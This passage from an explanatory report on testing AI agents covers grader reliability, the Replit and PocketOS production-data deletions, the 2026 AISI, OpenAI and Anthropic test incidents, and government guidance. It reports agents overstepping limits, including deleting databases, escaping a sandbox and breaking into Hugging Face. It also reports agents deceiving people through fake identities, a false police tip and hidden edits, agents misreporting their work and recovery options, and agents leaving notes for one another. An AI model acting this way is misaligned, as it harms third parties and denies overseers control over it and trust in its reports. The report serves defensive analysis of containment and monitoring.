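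The differences between groups of people are harder to dismiss. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. GPT-4o is an old model, so the gap may be smaller with newer models. But a test suite whose customers all write in the same style could not detect such a gap.

Sierra tested voice agents from three companies. The agents completed between 31% and 51% of tasks in clean audio, and between 26% and 38% with accents, background noise and interruptions. They often misheard a name or an email address and then couldn't confirm who was calling. Typed tests are therefore not enough for a shop that plans to have its refund agent answer the phone.

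### When the grader is a model

τ-bench and BizAgentBench use code as the main grader, which works because their tasks have definite right answers. It is harder to write code that decides whether an agent behaved safely when it began a fraud and then stopped to ask a question. The other half of the joint testing exercise, led by Singapore, used both people and models to make such judgements.

The institutes tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud or getting private information. Others were innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were innocent requests that could easily go wrong, such as sending information to someone who shares a name with another contact.

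The stronger agent passed an average of 46% of the tasks and the weaker one 23%. The failures include both dangerous behavior and incompetence, because an agent also failed if it couldn't complete a harmless task. In English, this happened on about 30% of the harmless tasks. The results also come from a single run in each language.

Unrealistic tools caused some of the problems. A simulated search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, didn't support the usual search commands, but the agents kept trying them. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation. One of them invented personal data for an official application while warning that people should use such simulations responsibly. An agent that detects a simulation may behave better or worse with real customers, so its test results are a poor guide to its reliability.

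Two other models judged the same runs as the human graders. One model's pass-or-fail verdicts differed from the humans' on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's differed on 23% to 41%. In one case, the model judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. When an agent started a harmful task and then paused for clarification, the humans failed it but some of the model judges passed it. The model judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but both were stricter on the Chinese tasks.

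If a judge's verdicts differ from people's on 25% of tasks, and every error goes the same way, the agent's score will be wrong by 25 percentage points. An agent that passes 40% of tasks when people grade it could then score 15% or 65%. If the errors cancel out, the score will be right, but a quarter of the verdicts will still be wrong. A developer who uses those verdicts to find faults will waste time on good runs and overlook bad ones.

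Models also rate conversations too highly when they judge them from the customer's point of view. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than real people's by 18% of the scale.

Human verdicts aren't a perfect standard either. The graders in the joint exercise sometimes disagreed about what counted as harm, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on the pass criteria for such cases early, which a team can do before it has an agent.

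## Replit's deleted database: what separate environments and permissions would have changed

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. Replit runs a website where customers describe the software they want and an agent writes it, a practice many people call vibe coding. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" in a post that NDTV reproduced.

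### Nine days in July

The customer was Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software founders. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes him calling the project "a commercial grade app". It was a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin had spent more than 100 hours on it in nine days.

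On 17 July, he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and misreporting the result of a code test. He also ordered a freeze. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the order as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

On 18 July, he found the data gone. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reports that the agent first told him the system had worked when he last logged in, "but now the database appears empty". When he questioned it, the agent said it had received empty query results, "panicked", and run database commands without permission. It had deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

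The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, because Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and the agent had destroyed every version. A day later, he tried the rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Neon, which hosted Replit's databases, kept a history of all changes, typically for up to seven days. Replit's own quick-start guide already explained that a rollback reverses database changes, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out. Masad explained that the agent did not have access to the right internal documents.

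Most of what the public knows about the agent's behaviour comes from screenshots Lemkin posted, and the accounts differ on some details. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Fast Company credits Replit. Lemkin's remark about giving an order eleven times in capitals refers to the freeze in one account and seems to refer to invented records in another.

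The agent's confession is not reliable evidence either. In it, the agent claimed to have destroyed "months of work", but the project was nine days old. A model explaining its own mistake writes something plausible that fits the conversation so far, so the word "panicked" reveals little about the cause.

### Why the freeze did not hold

In SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, Lemkin says the biggest problem was that the development and live versions of his app shared a database, which he had not realised. The agent needed to create and change tables to build the app, so it could also destroy live data, and the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation.

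An instruction such as "do not change anything" makes changes less likely, but the model reads it as text alongside the code, the error messages and the user's other requests. The model still has to recognise that the instruction applies to what it is about to do, and give it more weight than a problem that seems to need fixing. If the model gets this wrong, nothing else enforces the instruction.

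A permission works differently because software outside the model enforces it. When an agent sends a command to delete records, the database checks whether the agent's account is allowed to delete them. If it isn't, the database returns an error and the records remain. This check doesn't depend on the conversation, so it works the same whether the model overlooked the freeze, misunderstood it, or treated an empty result as an emergency.

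Repeating an instruction in capitals doesn't change what an agent has permission to do. On 20 July, Lemkin wrote that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit, and the agent broke his latest freeze seconds later. To enforce it, Replit would have had to make the code and the database read-only until Lemkin lifted the freeze.

Instructions are still necessary because permissions are crude. A payment system can cap a refund at $100, but it can't verify that a customer's kettle arrived cracked. A team should use permissions for rules that must hold every time and that simple software can check, and instructions, backed by tests, for rules that need judgement.

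### What each safeguard would have done

Replit could have tested for this failure. An engineer would fill a small app with invented contacts, tell the agent to make no changes, make a query return nothing, and ask the agent what was wrong. A grader would compare the code and the database with copies from before the trial, and fail the agent if anything had changed. A second grader could check what the agent said about recovery against the restore points that existed.

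Since the agent broke another freeze so quickly, a few trials would probably have shown that it made unauthorised changes. Deleting a database may be much rarer, and even fifty trials without a deletion are compatible with a deletion rate of nearly 6%. Nobody can work out the real rate from this incident, because there is no count of the sessions in which the agent obeyed a freeze.

The test is also easy to design now that everyone knows what happened. Nobody has shown that a team writing its tests earlier would have thought to combine a freeze, an empty query result and live data in one test. But "change nothing during a freeze" is a known constraint, which even Husain and Shankar would be willing to test early. If the agent had failed that test, Replit would still have had to decide how to respond, and a stricter prompt would only have added another instruction that the agent could ignore.

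The test also needs a database that the agent can safely destroy. Lemkin found that Replit could not guarantee it would run even an ordinary test of his code without deleting a database. While the app had only one database, testing the freeze might have wiped out his contacts, so the sandbox had to come before the tests.

A separate development database would have limited the damage from the same mistake. The agent would have built and experimented with invented or copied records, while the app's users relied on a production database that the agent couldn't change. It might still have broken the freeze, emptied the tables and given the wrong answer about recovery, but Lemkin would have lost only some test data and perhaps an afternoon of work.

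A credential without delete rights would have blocked the command even in a shared database, but it's hard to give such a credential to an agent that is building an app. In PostgreSQL, the database system Replit used, the account that creates a table can also delete it. An account that can't delete records may still be able to replace every name with a blank. The practical solution is to give the agent full rights over the development database and, at most, permission to read the production one, which is much easier once the two are separate.

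If the database had kept its own log of commands, the log would have shown that the agent's account deleted the contents, which the agent left out when it first said "the database appears empty." The log would not have prevented the deletion.

Lemkin needed a list of restore points to check the agent's claim that recovery was impossible. That false claim could have done more harm than the deletion. Neon typically kept no more than a week of history, so a customer who believed the agent and gave up might have lost the data for good. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knows to challenge such statements.

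An approval step would have stopped the deletion if software had enforced it, with the platform holding the command until a person accepted it. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) quotes Lemkin's earlier instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", but nothing forced the agent to pause.

Approval then depends on the person reading and understanding each request. Someone who has to approve every change over 100 hours of work will soon stop reading them, so the platform should ask only about destructive commands and describe their effect in plain words, such as "This will delete the records of 1,206 executives." Lemkin was working without a developer and might have accepted a raw database command without understanding it.

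### What Replit changed

Masad announced changes on 20 July, two days after Lemkin's first posts about the deletion. The most important dealt with permissions and recovery.

| Announced in July 2025 | What Replit has now | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | The agent can read production data but not change it | The platform |
| Easier restoration from backups | Development databases return to a checkpoint; production databases return to a chosen time | The platform, once a person asks |
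| A planning-only mode | Users ask for a plan and say that they don't want it carried out | Mostly the model |
| Access to Replit's internal documents | The agent can look up how recovery works | Nothing; the agent may still get it wrong |

Replit first separated development and production databases for new apps, and developers had to move changes into production by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Under the stricter current rules, described in Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent reads live data through a read replica, a copy that stays up to date but can't alter the original. When the owner publishes a new version of the app, Replit flags any change to the tables that could remove data. The owner can test the new version on a copy of the production system, and Replit changes the real one only after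 the owner approves.

This closely follows the analysis above but leaves two gaps. The agent can still remove a column in development, and if the owner approves the change without understanding it, the live data in that column will be deleted. The protection also covers only databases that Replit manages. If an owner connects the app to an outside database, that database's safety depends on the permissions set there.

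Replit did not shut down the last shared databases from its older system until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin lost his data. Customers can restore a production database only to a point within the past 7 days on the cheaper Core plan, or the past 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans, according to Replit's *Data recovery*.

The separation between planning and building, however, has weakened. When Replit (2025) introduced the planning mode on 5 September, it was a separate mode for questions and plans, with a build mode for carrying them out. Replit's *Plan vs Build mode* now describes planning without a separate mode and advises, "Tell Replit explicitly if you want a plan without implementation." Lemkin relied on this kind of instruction. Relying on one is less dangerous now, because an agent that ignores it can't change the production database, but it doesn't enforce a code freeze.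 Lemkin had doubted from the start that a planning mode would enforce one.

The changes Masad announced included no new tests. Replit may have added some privately, but the announced changes would protect a customer even from an agent that failed the freeze test.

### A deletion at PocketOS in 2026

Separate environments don't help much if the agent can find a credential that works in both. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, had a staging environment, a copy of its system for trying out changes. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working there on a routine task.

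In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes what happened next. The agent ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production volume in nine seconds, with a single request.

The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database.

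PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane complains that Railway had no way to limit tokens. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, although Railway did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have blocked the deletion, but one limited to production might not have, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes mainly restrict where a token works rather than what it can do.

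The backups were on the same volume, so PocketOS had to restore a copy that was three months old. The next day, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered all the data. It also changed its API so that deletions can be undone for 48 hours, as they already could be on its website. That delay would help regardless of which token an agent used.

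Railway already had some tests. Crane says that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, responded to the news with "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Railway tests its own agent on real cases and holds that agent's destructive actions for a person to review. If those were the evals Cooper meant, they covered the wrong agent, since the request came from Cursor through an older route that skipped the review. Railway could have tested that route without an AI model by sending a delete request with a token meant for web addresses and checking that the system refused it, and this test would have failed every time.

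## Tests that reached real systems: the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

To find out whether an agent will delete a database during a freeze, a team has to give it a database and the power to delete it. An agent can therefore do damage during a test as well as after release. In 2026, three organisations with long experience of testing learned that agents in their own tests had acted on real systems and people.

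The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents open internet access. OpenAI cut its agents off from the internet, but they got out. Anthropic sent an agent to real websites with a list of things it must not do. Most of the agents were taking hacking tests, which are far more dangerous than a suite of refund tasks. But the Anthropic agent that sent the police a false tip about a murder was only doing sample tasks on web pages, which is how many ordinary companies test agents.

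### Three days at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent can practise attacks. The agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare a new range with an existing one. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from AISI's other systems.

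Two choices made the test riskier than normal use of the same models. AISI left internet access open, partly so the agents could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour in released products. With the filters on, a low score could mean either that the model lacked the skill or that a filter stopped it. Both choices were common among evaluators.

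On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The testers began reading the agent's activity within minutes. They found it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions, the earliest on 25 July.

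| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software that other people use. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

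One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. Resetting the virtual machines between runs did not remove them from GitHub, so the runs were not independent, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, but that is a poor estimate of how often it would do so from a clean start.

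The agents reached the outside world through a connection that AISI had given them, so a stronger virtual machine would not have stopped them. AISI stresses that no agent escaped from the sandbox. None tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's own systems.

AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident, largely because people uninvolved in the test were careful. A human maintainer caught the malicious code and refused to approve it, despite the invented identities. A suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

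### Why the agents went beyond the task

According to AISI, the agents did all this to solve the challenge. Nobody told them to deceive anyone, but they kept looking for ways to solve it, and some of the ways they found involved deception.

In some runs, AISI had set up the prompt wrongly, so the agent believed it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope. A refund team that writes an unsolvable task usually gets nothing worse than a misleading score, but the same kind of mistake can push a persistent agent with an open connection towards real targets. Prompt errors can't be the whole explanation, however, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

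The prompt also did not forbid the agents from using the internet against real people. AISI had not thought such an instruction necessary for models that had been through alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as people intend. An explicit ban might have helped, although Replit's agent ignored one.

AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it published a finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

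The remaining cause was a lack of monitoring for actions outside the evaluation's scope. AISI's security team was watching for unusual traffic in general, so if the agent had sent its data by a more ordinary route, the alert might have come later or not at all.

AISI calls the evidence mixed on whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. The question matters for judging the model's character, but much less for designing the test, because the maintainer would have received the same messages either way.

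### OpenAI's closed test and the alert of 27 June

OpenAI had already tried an obvious remedy for AISI's problem, removing the internet connection. Its technical report describes tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent ran in an isolated container with no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal package service, which fetched it from outside. As at AISI, the filters used in released products were off.

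The incident became public in July, but the first signs appeared in May, during training.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent whose task needs files it cannot reach tries to get outside through the package service and fails |
| 13 May | Agents in separate runs start to find notes that others have left on the service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time, an internal team sees some of the notes and the forbidden access |
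| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test take administrator control of the service |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the test and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After the service fails under the load, OpenAI takes it offline and cancels the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
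| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face, informs the company and begins containment |

The agents had guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. A score based on copied answers does not measure whether a model can solve the exercises, although breaking into Hugging Face to get them took considerable hacking ability.

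The harm was worse at OpenAI even though its sandbox was much stricter than AISI's. Isolation is still useful, but a sandbox with one opening is only as secure as whatever protects that opening. In OpenAI's case, that was ordinary office software, and OpenAI had asked the agents to be as good at hacking as possible.

The decision on 27 June is the clearest missed chance to intervene. By then, OpenAI had an alert, knew which test had caused it, and had staff on call who could recommend stopping the test. Two weeks later, the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in, because later runs used a different flaw, but it would have given people a reason to ask what the agents were doing before the tests continued.

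OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about on 5 and 6 July, and the tests were running again a day later. The people in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents had been communicating. OpenAI notes that the research model had trained while the first set of notes existed. The model may therefore have kept the habit of looking for another route after OpenAI closed the first.

Another weakness was that OpenAI had given agents in many workloads the same credential for the package service, which they used to leave each other notes. With a separate credential for each run, OpenAI could have seen more easily which agent had done what and cut off one run without disturbing the rest. It removed the shared credential from new workloads in July, after the service failed.

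### Anthropic's agent on the police website

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start a large review of its own records to find out whether its models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed (Fortune, 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

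The prompts in those tests falsely stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access. This was arguably worse than saying nothing, because a model that has been told it has no connection has good reason to treat any system it finds as part of the exercise.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took during more ordinary work. Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got round the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal impact.

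The false tip dates from 18 July. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercially available model, to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

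Claude had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A false tip doesn't destroy anything, so Claude arguably broke none of its rules. Lists of forbidden actions often have gaps like this because whoever writes them has to think of everything in advance. If the browser had blocked all form submissions on outside websites, it would have stopped the tip to the police even if nobody had foreseen it.

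The police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to an investigator. As at AISI, somebody else's safeguard limited the harm.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after Claude sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October and called the delay "unacceptable".

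Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models, because it attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, where Claude can't complete a task as given and sometimes works around a restriction instead of stopping. AISI explains its own incident in much the same way, and OpenAI's agents first tried to get outside because their task needed files they couldn't reach.

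### Recording an action and noticing it

All three organisations had good enough records to work out later what had happened, but the records were much less useful for noticing it at the time.

| | AISI | OpenAI | Anthropic's false tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Virtual machines with open internet access | Isolated containers with no direct internet access | Live websites, by design |
| Logging | Transcripts that let staff review all 122 runs | Records that let investigators reconstruct the agents' actions | Test logs that contained the tip |
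| Time until detection | About 3 days | 11 days from the July breakout, with earlier warnings in May and June | 72 days |
| Who noticed first | AISI's security team | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
| Power to stop | AISI stopped all runs within an hour of the alert | Staff advised against stopping on 27 June; containment began on 20 July | The tip had already gone; Anthropic later cut off live access |

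The detection times don't rank the three fairly. A false tip takes one click and produces no unusual traffic, whereas a three-day campaign on GitHub gives a security team many chances to notice something odd. AISI may also have been lucky in how its agent sent data.

Anthropic took about seven months to find an older incident, even though it had the transcript. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside organisation's systems during a hacking test. Anthropic found the incident in August, after missing it in a July review of about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent's search, which left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set while gathering material for an outside review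 by METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four break-ins and nothing else of similar severity. Anthropic reported this on 9 September, less than three weeks before it found the false tip. The two findings are compatible, because the search was for break-ins and did not rule out much smaller matters like the tip.

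In May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding still did not see why the notes mattered. An observation is useful only if it reaches somebody who understands it and can act on it. That may take one message in a small company, but a team in a large one needs to know in advance whom to tell.

If a harmful action takes only a second, a monitor is useful only if it checks the action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a classifier that does this. When a model appears to be attacking or escaping its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It would be well suited to stopping the break-ins. It probably wouldn't have caught the false tip, because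 Claude was supposed to be on the internet and filling in a form doesn't look like an escape.

### Realism against containment

AISI and OpenAI took these risks to find out what the models can do. If a test withholds a tool that any attacker could download, a dangerous model may fail and look safe. The developer might then release it with weak safeguards, which could do much more harm than a bad test. Sealing everything off is therefore also a risk, although it falls on people later.

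AISI could still have kept most of the realism with much less exposure. It opened the internet so that agents could download tools, which doesn't require having a GitHub account or messaging a maintainer. An evaluator can put copies of common tools inside the sandbox, or allow connections only to a short list of sites. If an agent needs something else, the transcript will contain the refused request, and a person can decide whether to add it. AISI already used detailed network controls of this kind in all its other evaluations.

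But OpenAI's package service was this sort of compromise, and it failed. An evaluator should therefore assume that the first barrier will fail and ask what would stop the agent next. OpenAI similarly concludes that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack have to be independent of one another. If a separate system had limited the package service to a few approved addresses, control of the service alone would not have given the agents access to the whole internet.

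The choice to switch off filters also combined two decisions that evaluators can make separately, whether to remove refusals and whether to remove monitoring. A filter that makes the model refuse to hack will lower its score in a hacking test, so evaluators have to remove it. A monitor that only checks what the agent is targeting needn't affect the score until the agent leaves the test. OpenAI says the system-level guardrails in its released products would have recognised the Hugging Face break-in as unsafe, but the tested models ran without them.

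Monitoring a hacking test is harder than monitoring a refund agent because the evaluator asked for an attack, so the monitor can't just look for suspicious commands. It can instead check whether the commands target machines in the practice network, which is much easier for software than judging an agent's intentions.

Evaluators can sometimes build a copy of the outside world. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack targets software that other people rely on. Mythos 5 had attempted one in July, so AISI had in effect turned that incident into a test with no real maintainer to deceive.

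Agents may notice that they are in a simulation, as some did in the joint testing exercise. In April, AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, and it identified the institute by name despite AISI's countermeasures. An agent may act differently when it suspects a test, so the rate of bad behaviour in a simulation may not match the rate in real use. But an attack on a simulated project is still a strong reason not to connect the agent to real ones.

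Containment can also make the results more accurate. Open access let AISI's later agents reuse what earlier ones had left on GitHub and let OpenAI's agents search for the answers, so neither organisation measured quite what it intended to. A closed test would have given each agent the same starting point and forced it to solve the problem itself.

The main drawback of better containment so far has been slower work. OpenAI said that its stricter controls would slow its research. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. By then, it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations, and changed how it designs the tests and their environments. It described these changes as a first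 phase.

AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, and its staff check that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests by late October. AISI hasn't yet published evidence of how well the new controls work. A few months without incident wouldn't be enough to show that they do, since 112 of the original 122 runs also went as planned.

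### What to have ready before the first run

A team testing a refund agent needs far less than AISI does, but it still has to prepare before running any tasks. If the shop ran 40 refund tasks five times each against its live payment system, with a limit of $100 per refund, the agent could pay out up to $20,000 in an afternoon, and real customers would receive confirmations for refunds they never asked for. The team should replace the payment system with a stand-in that records requests but moves no money, and send every email to a mailbox it owns.

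A browser agent is harder to contain because its job is to use other people's websites. The team can save copies of the pages it needs and point the forms at the team's own server. The copies will go out of date and won't respond exactly as the live sites do, but this matters little for most tests. If the agent has to use a live site, the team should ask the site's owner first and have the browser block submissions by default.

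Next, someone should check that the sandbox is closed. A short script with no AI in it can try to reach an outside address at the start of every run and cancel the run if it succeeds. This would probably have prevented all four break-ins in Anthropic's hacking tests, where people believed the outside connection was off when it was on. It would not have helped OpenAI, because the direct connection was already off. For agents with strong hacking skills, the team also has to test whether the agent can break out of the sandbox. In March, AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark for measuring this safely.

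A rehearsal with the agent itself is less reassuring. At AISI, about 1 run in 12 involved unsanctioned actions. If that were the true rate and the runs were independent, there would be a 42% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions in a ten-run rehearsal (11/12 to the tenth power). The controls need to be in place during the rehearsal too.

The credentials in a test should work only in that test, belong to one run, and expire soon afterwards. In *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends using short-lived credentials, rehearsing an emergency shutdown, and not relying on prompts alone. PocketOS lost its data through a token that worked where nobody expected it to, and leaving old tokens in a test environment risks the same kind of accident.

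The agent also needs an acceptable way to stop without finishing a task. Persistence played a part in all three organisations' cases, and an agent that gets credit only for finishing has no reason to stop when it can't finish honestly. The team should run its reference solution in the sandbox to check that each task intended to be solvable can be solved there. It should also tell the agent that it may report a task as impossible, and include some impossible tasks where that report is the correct answer. A refund agent needs to be able to report this anyway, for times when the payment system is down.

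The team should decide what will stop a test, and who can stop it, before anyone is under pressure to meet a deadline. One simple rule is to end the run if the agent acts on any system that isn't part of its task, and not to restart it until someone has read the transcript. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents in a test were probing the research network around them. Under such a rule, they would not have had to decide whether that was serious enough to stop the run.

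## The order that governments recommend: the Five Eyes and Singapore guidance

After a shop has safely tested its refund agent, it must decide how much real money the agent may handle and who will supervise it. Government agencies published two detailed guides to running agents in the first half of 2026, and both cover an agent's permissions before its tests.

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. It wrote the guidance with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The guidance is mostly about security, and its intended readers include government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure.

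Singapore's guide is slightly older. It launched on 22 January, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and the current version is *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026). It includes case studies that companies contributed about their own systems, so any results in them need some caution.

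### Where each safeguard comes

The Five Eyes agencies divide the work into four stages. During design, developers decide where a person can approve, interrupt or reverse the agent's work, and they give each agent an identity with limited permissions. During development, they evaluate the agent, test it in a sandbox and build in logging. At deployment, the organisation widens the agent's access in phases. While the agent operates, people monitor it, approve its high-impact actions and keep checking its permissions.

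In Singapore's framework, an organisation starts by choosing a suitable use for the agent and limiting its tools, autonomy and identity. It then decides who is responsible for what, and which actions need a person's approval. The third part covers technical controls, including testing before release, followed by a gradual rollout with monitoring. The last part covers what users need to know.

| Safeguard, in the order "tests first" implies | Five Eyes guide | Singapore framework |
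|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Development, then throughout deployment and operation | Third part, before release and again after it |
| Sandbox | Design, as a prerequisite; development, for testing | First part, to limit damage; third part, for testing |
| Identity | Design | First part |
| Logging | Development, with monitoring in operation | Third part, mainly after release |
| Override | Design, with approvals in operation | Second part |

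Both guides start with what the agent is allowed to do, but neither sets a strict sequence. IMDA expects organisations to return to the earlier parts when monitoring reveals a problem, and the Five Eyes agencies want evaluation to continue throughout development.

### Why permissions come before tests

Before any of this, an organisation has to decide whether to use an agent at all. IMDA points out that ordinary software with fixed steps suits some jobs better. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter and say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out the refund agent, which moves money and reads customers' addresses. A shop following this advice could have the agent prepare refunds for a person to pay.

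Permissions probably come next because they define the system that the team will test. For example, two refund agents might have the same model and prompt but different payment limits. One can pay any amount, so the team has to test whether a persuasive customer could talk it into refunding $6,400. The other can pay no more than $100 at a time because the payment system rejects anything larger, and an engineer can check that limit without involving a model.

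If the team tests the first agent and adds the limit afterwards, some of the test results no longer apply. With the limit in place, the agent might respond to a refused $640 payment by making seven smaller ones, a failure that couldn't have appeared in the earlier tests. (The limit should therefore apply to the whole order.) Adding a permission after testing is worse, because the agent is released with a power that nobody has tested.

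This is a good reason to run the final tests after setting the permissions, but not to put off writing the tests. The shop can decide on the first day that a cracked kettle should lead to a refund of $64. A list of such tasks helps it choose the permissions. The agent needs to look up orders, request refunds and send messages. If none of the tasks involves deleting an account, the agent doesn't need permission to delete one. Malandrino's checklist follows much the same order.

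### One refund, step by step

Identity controls are easiest to explain by following a single payment. Suppose the shop uses a support agent to talk to Mr Okafor about his kettle and a payment agent to send the money. The controls below combine the two guides' advice, but the details are invented.

1. Each agent has its own identity. The support agent identifies itself with a cryptographic key that no employee or other agent uses.
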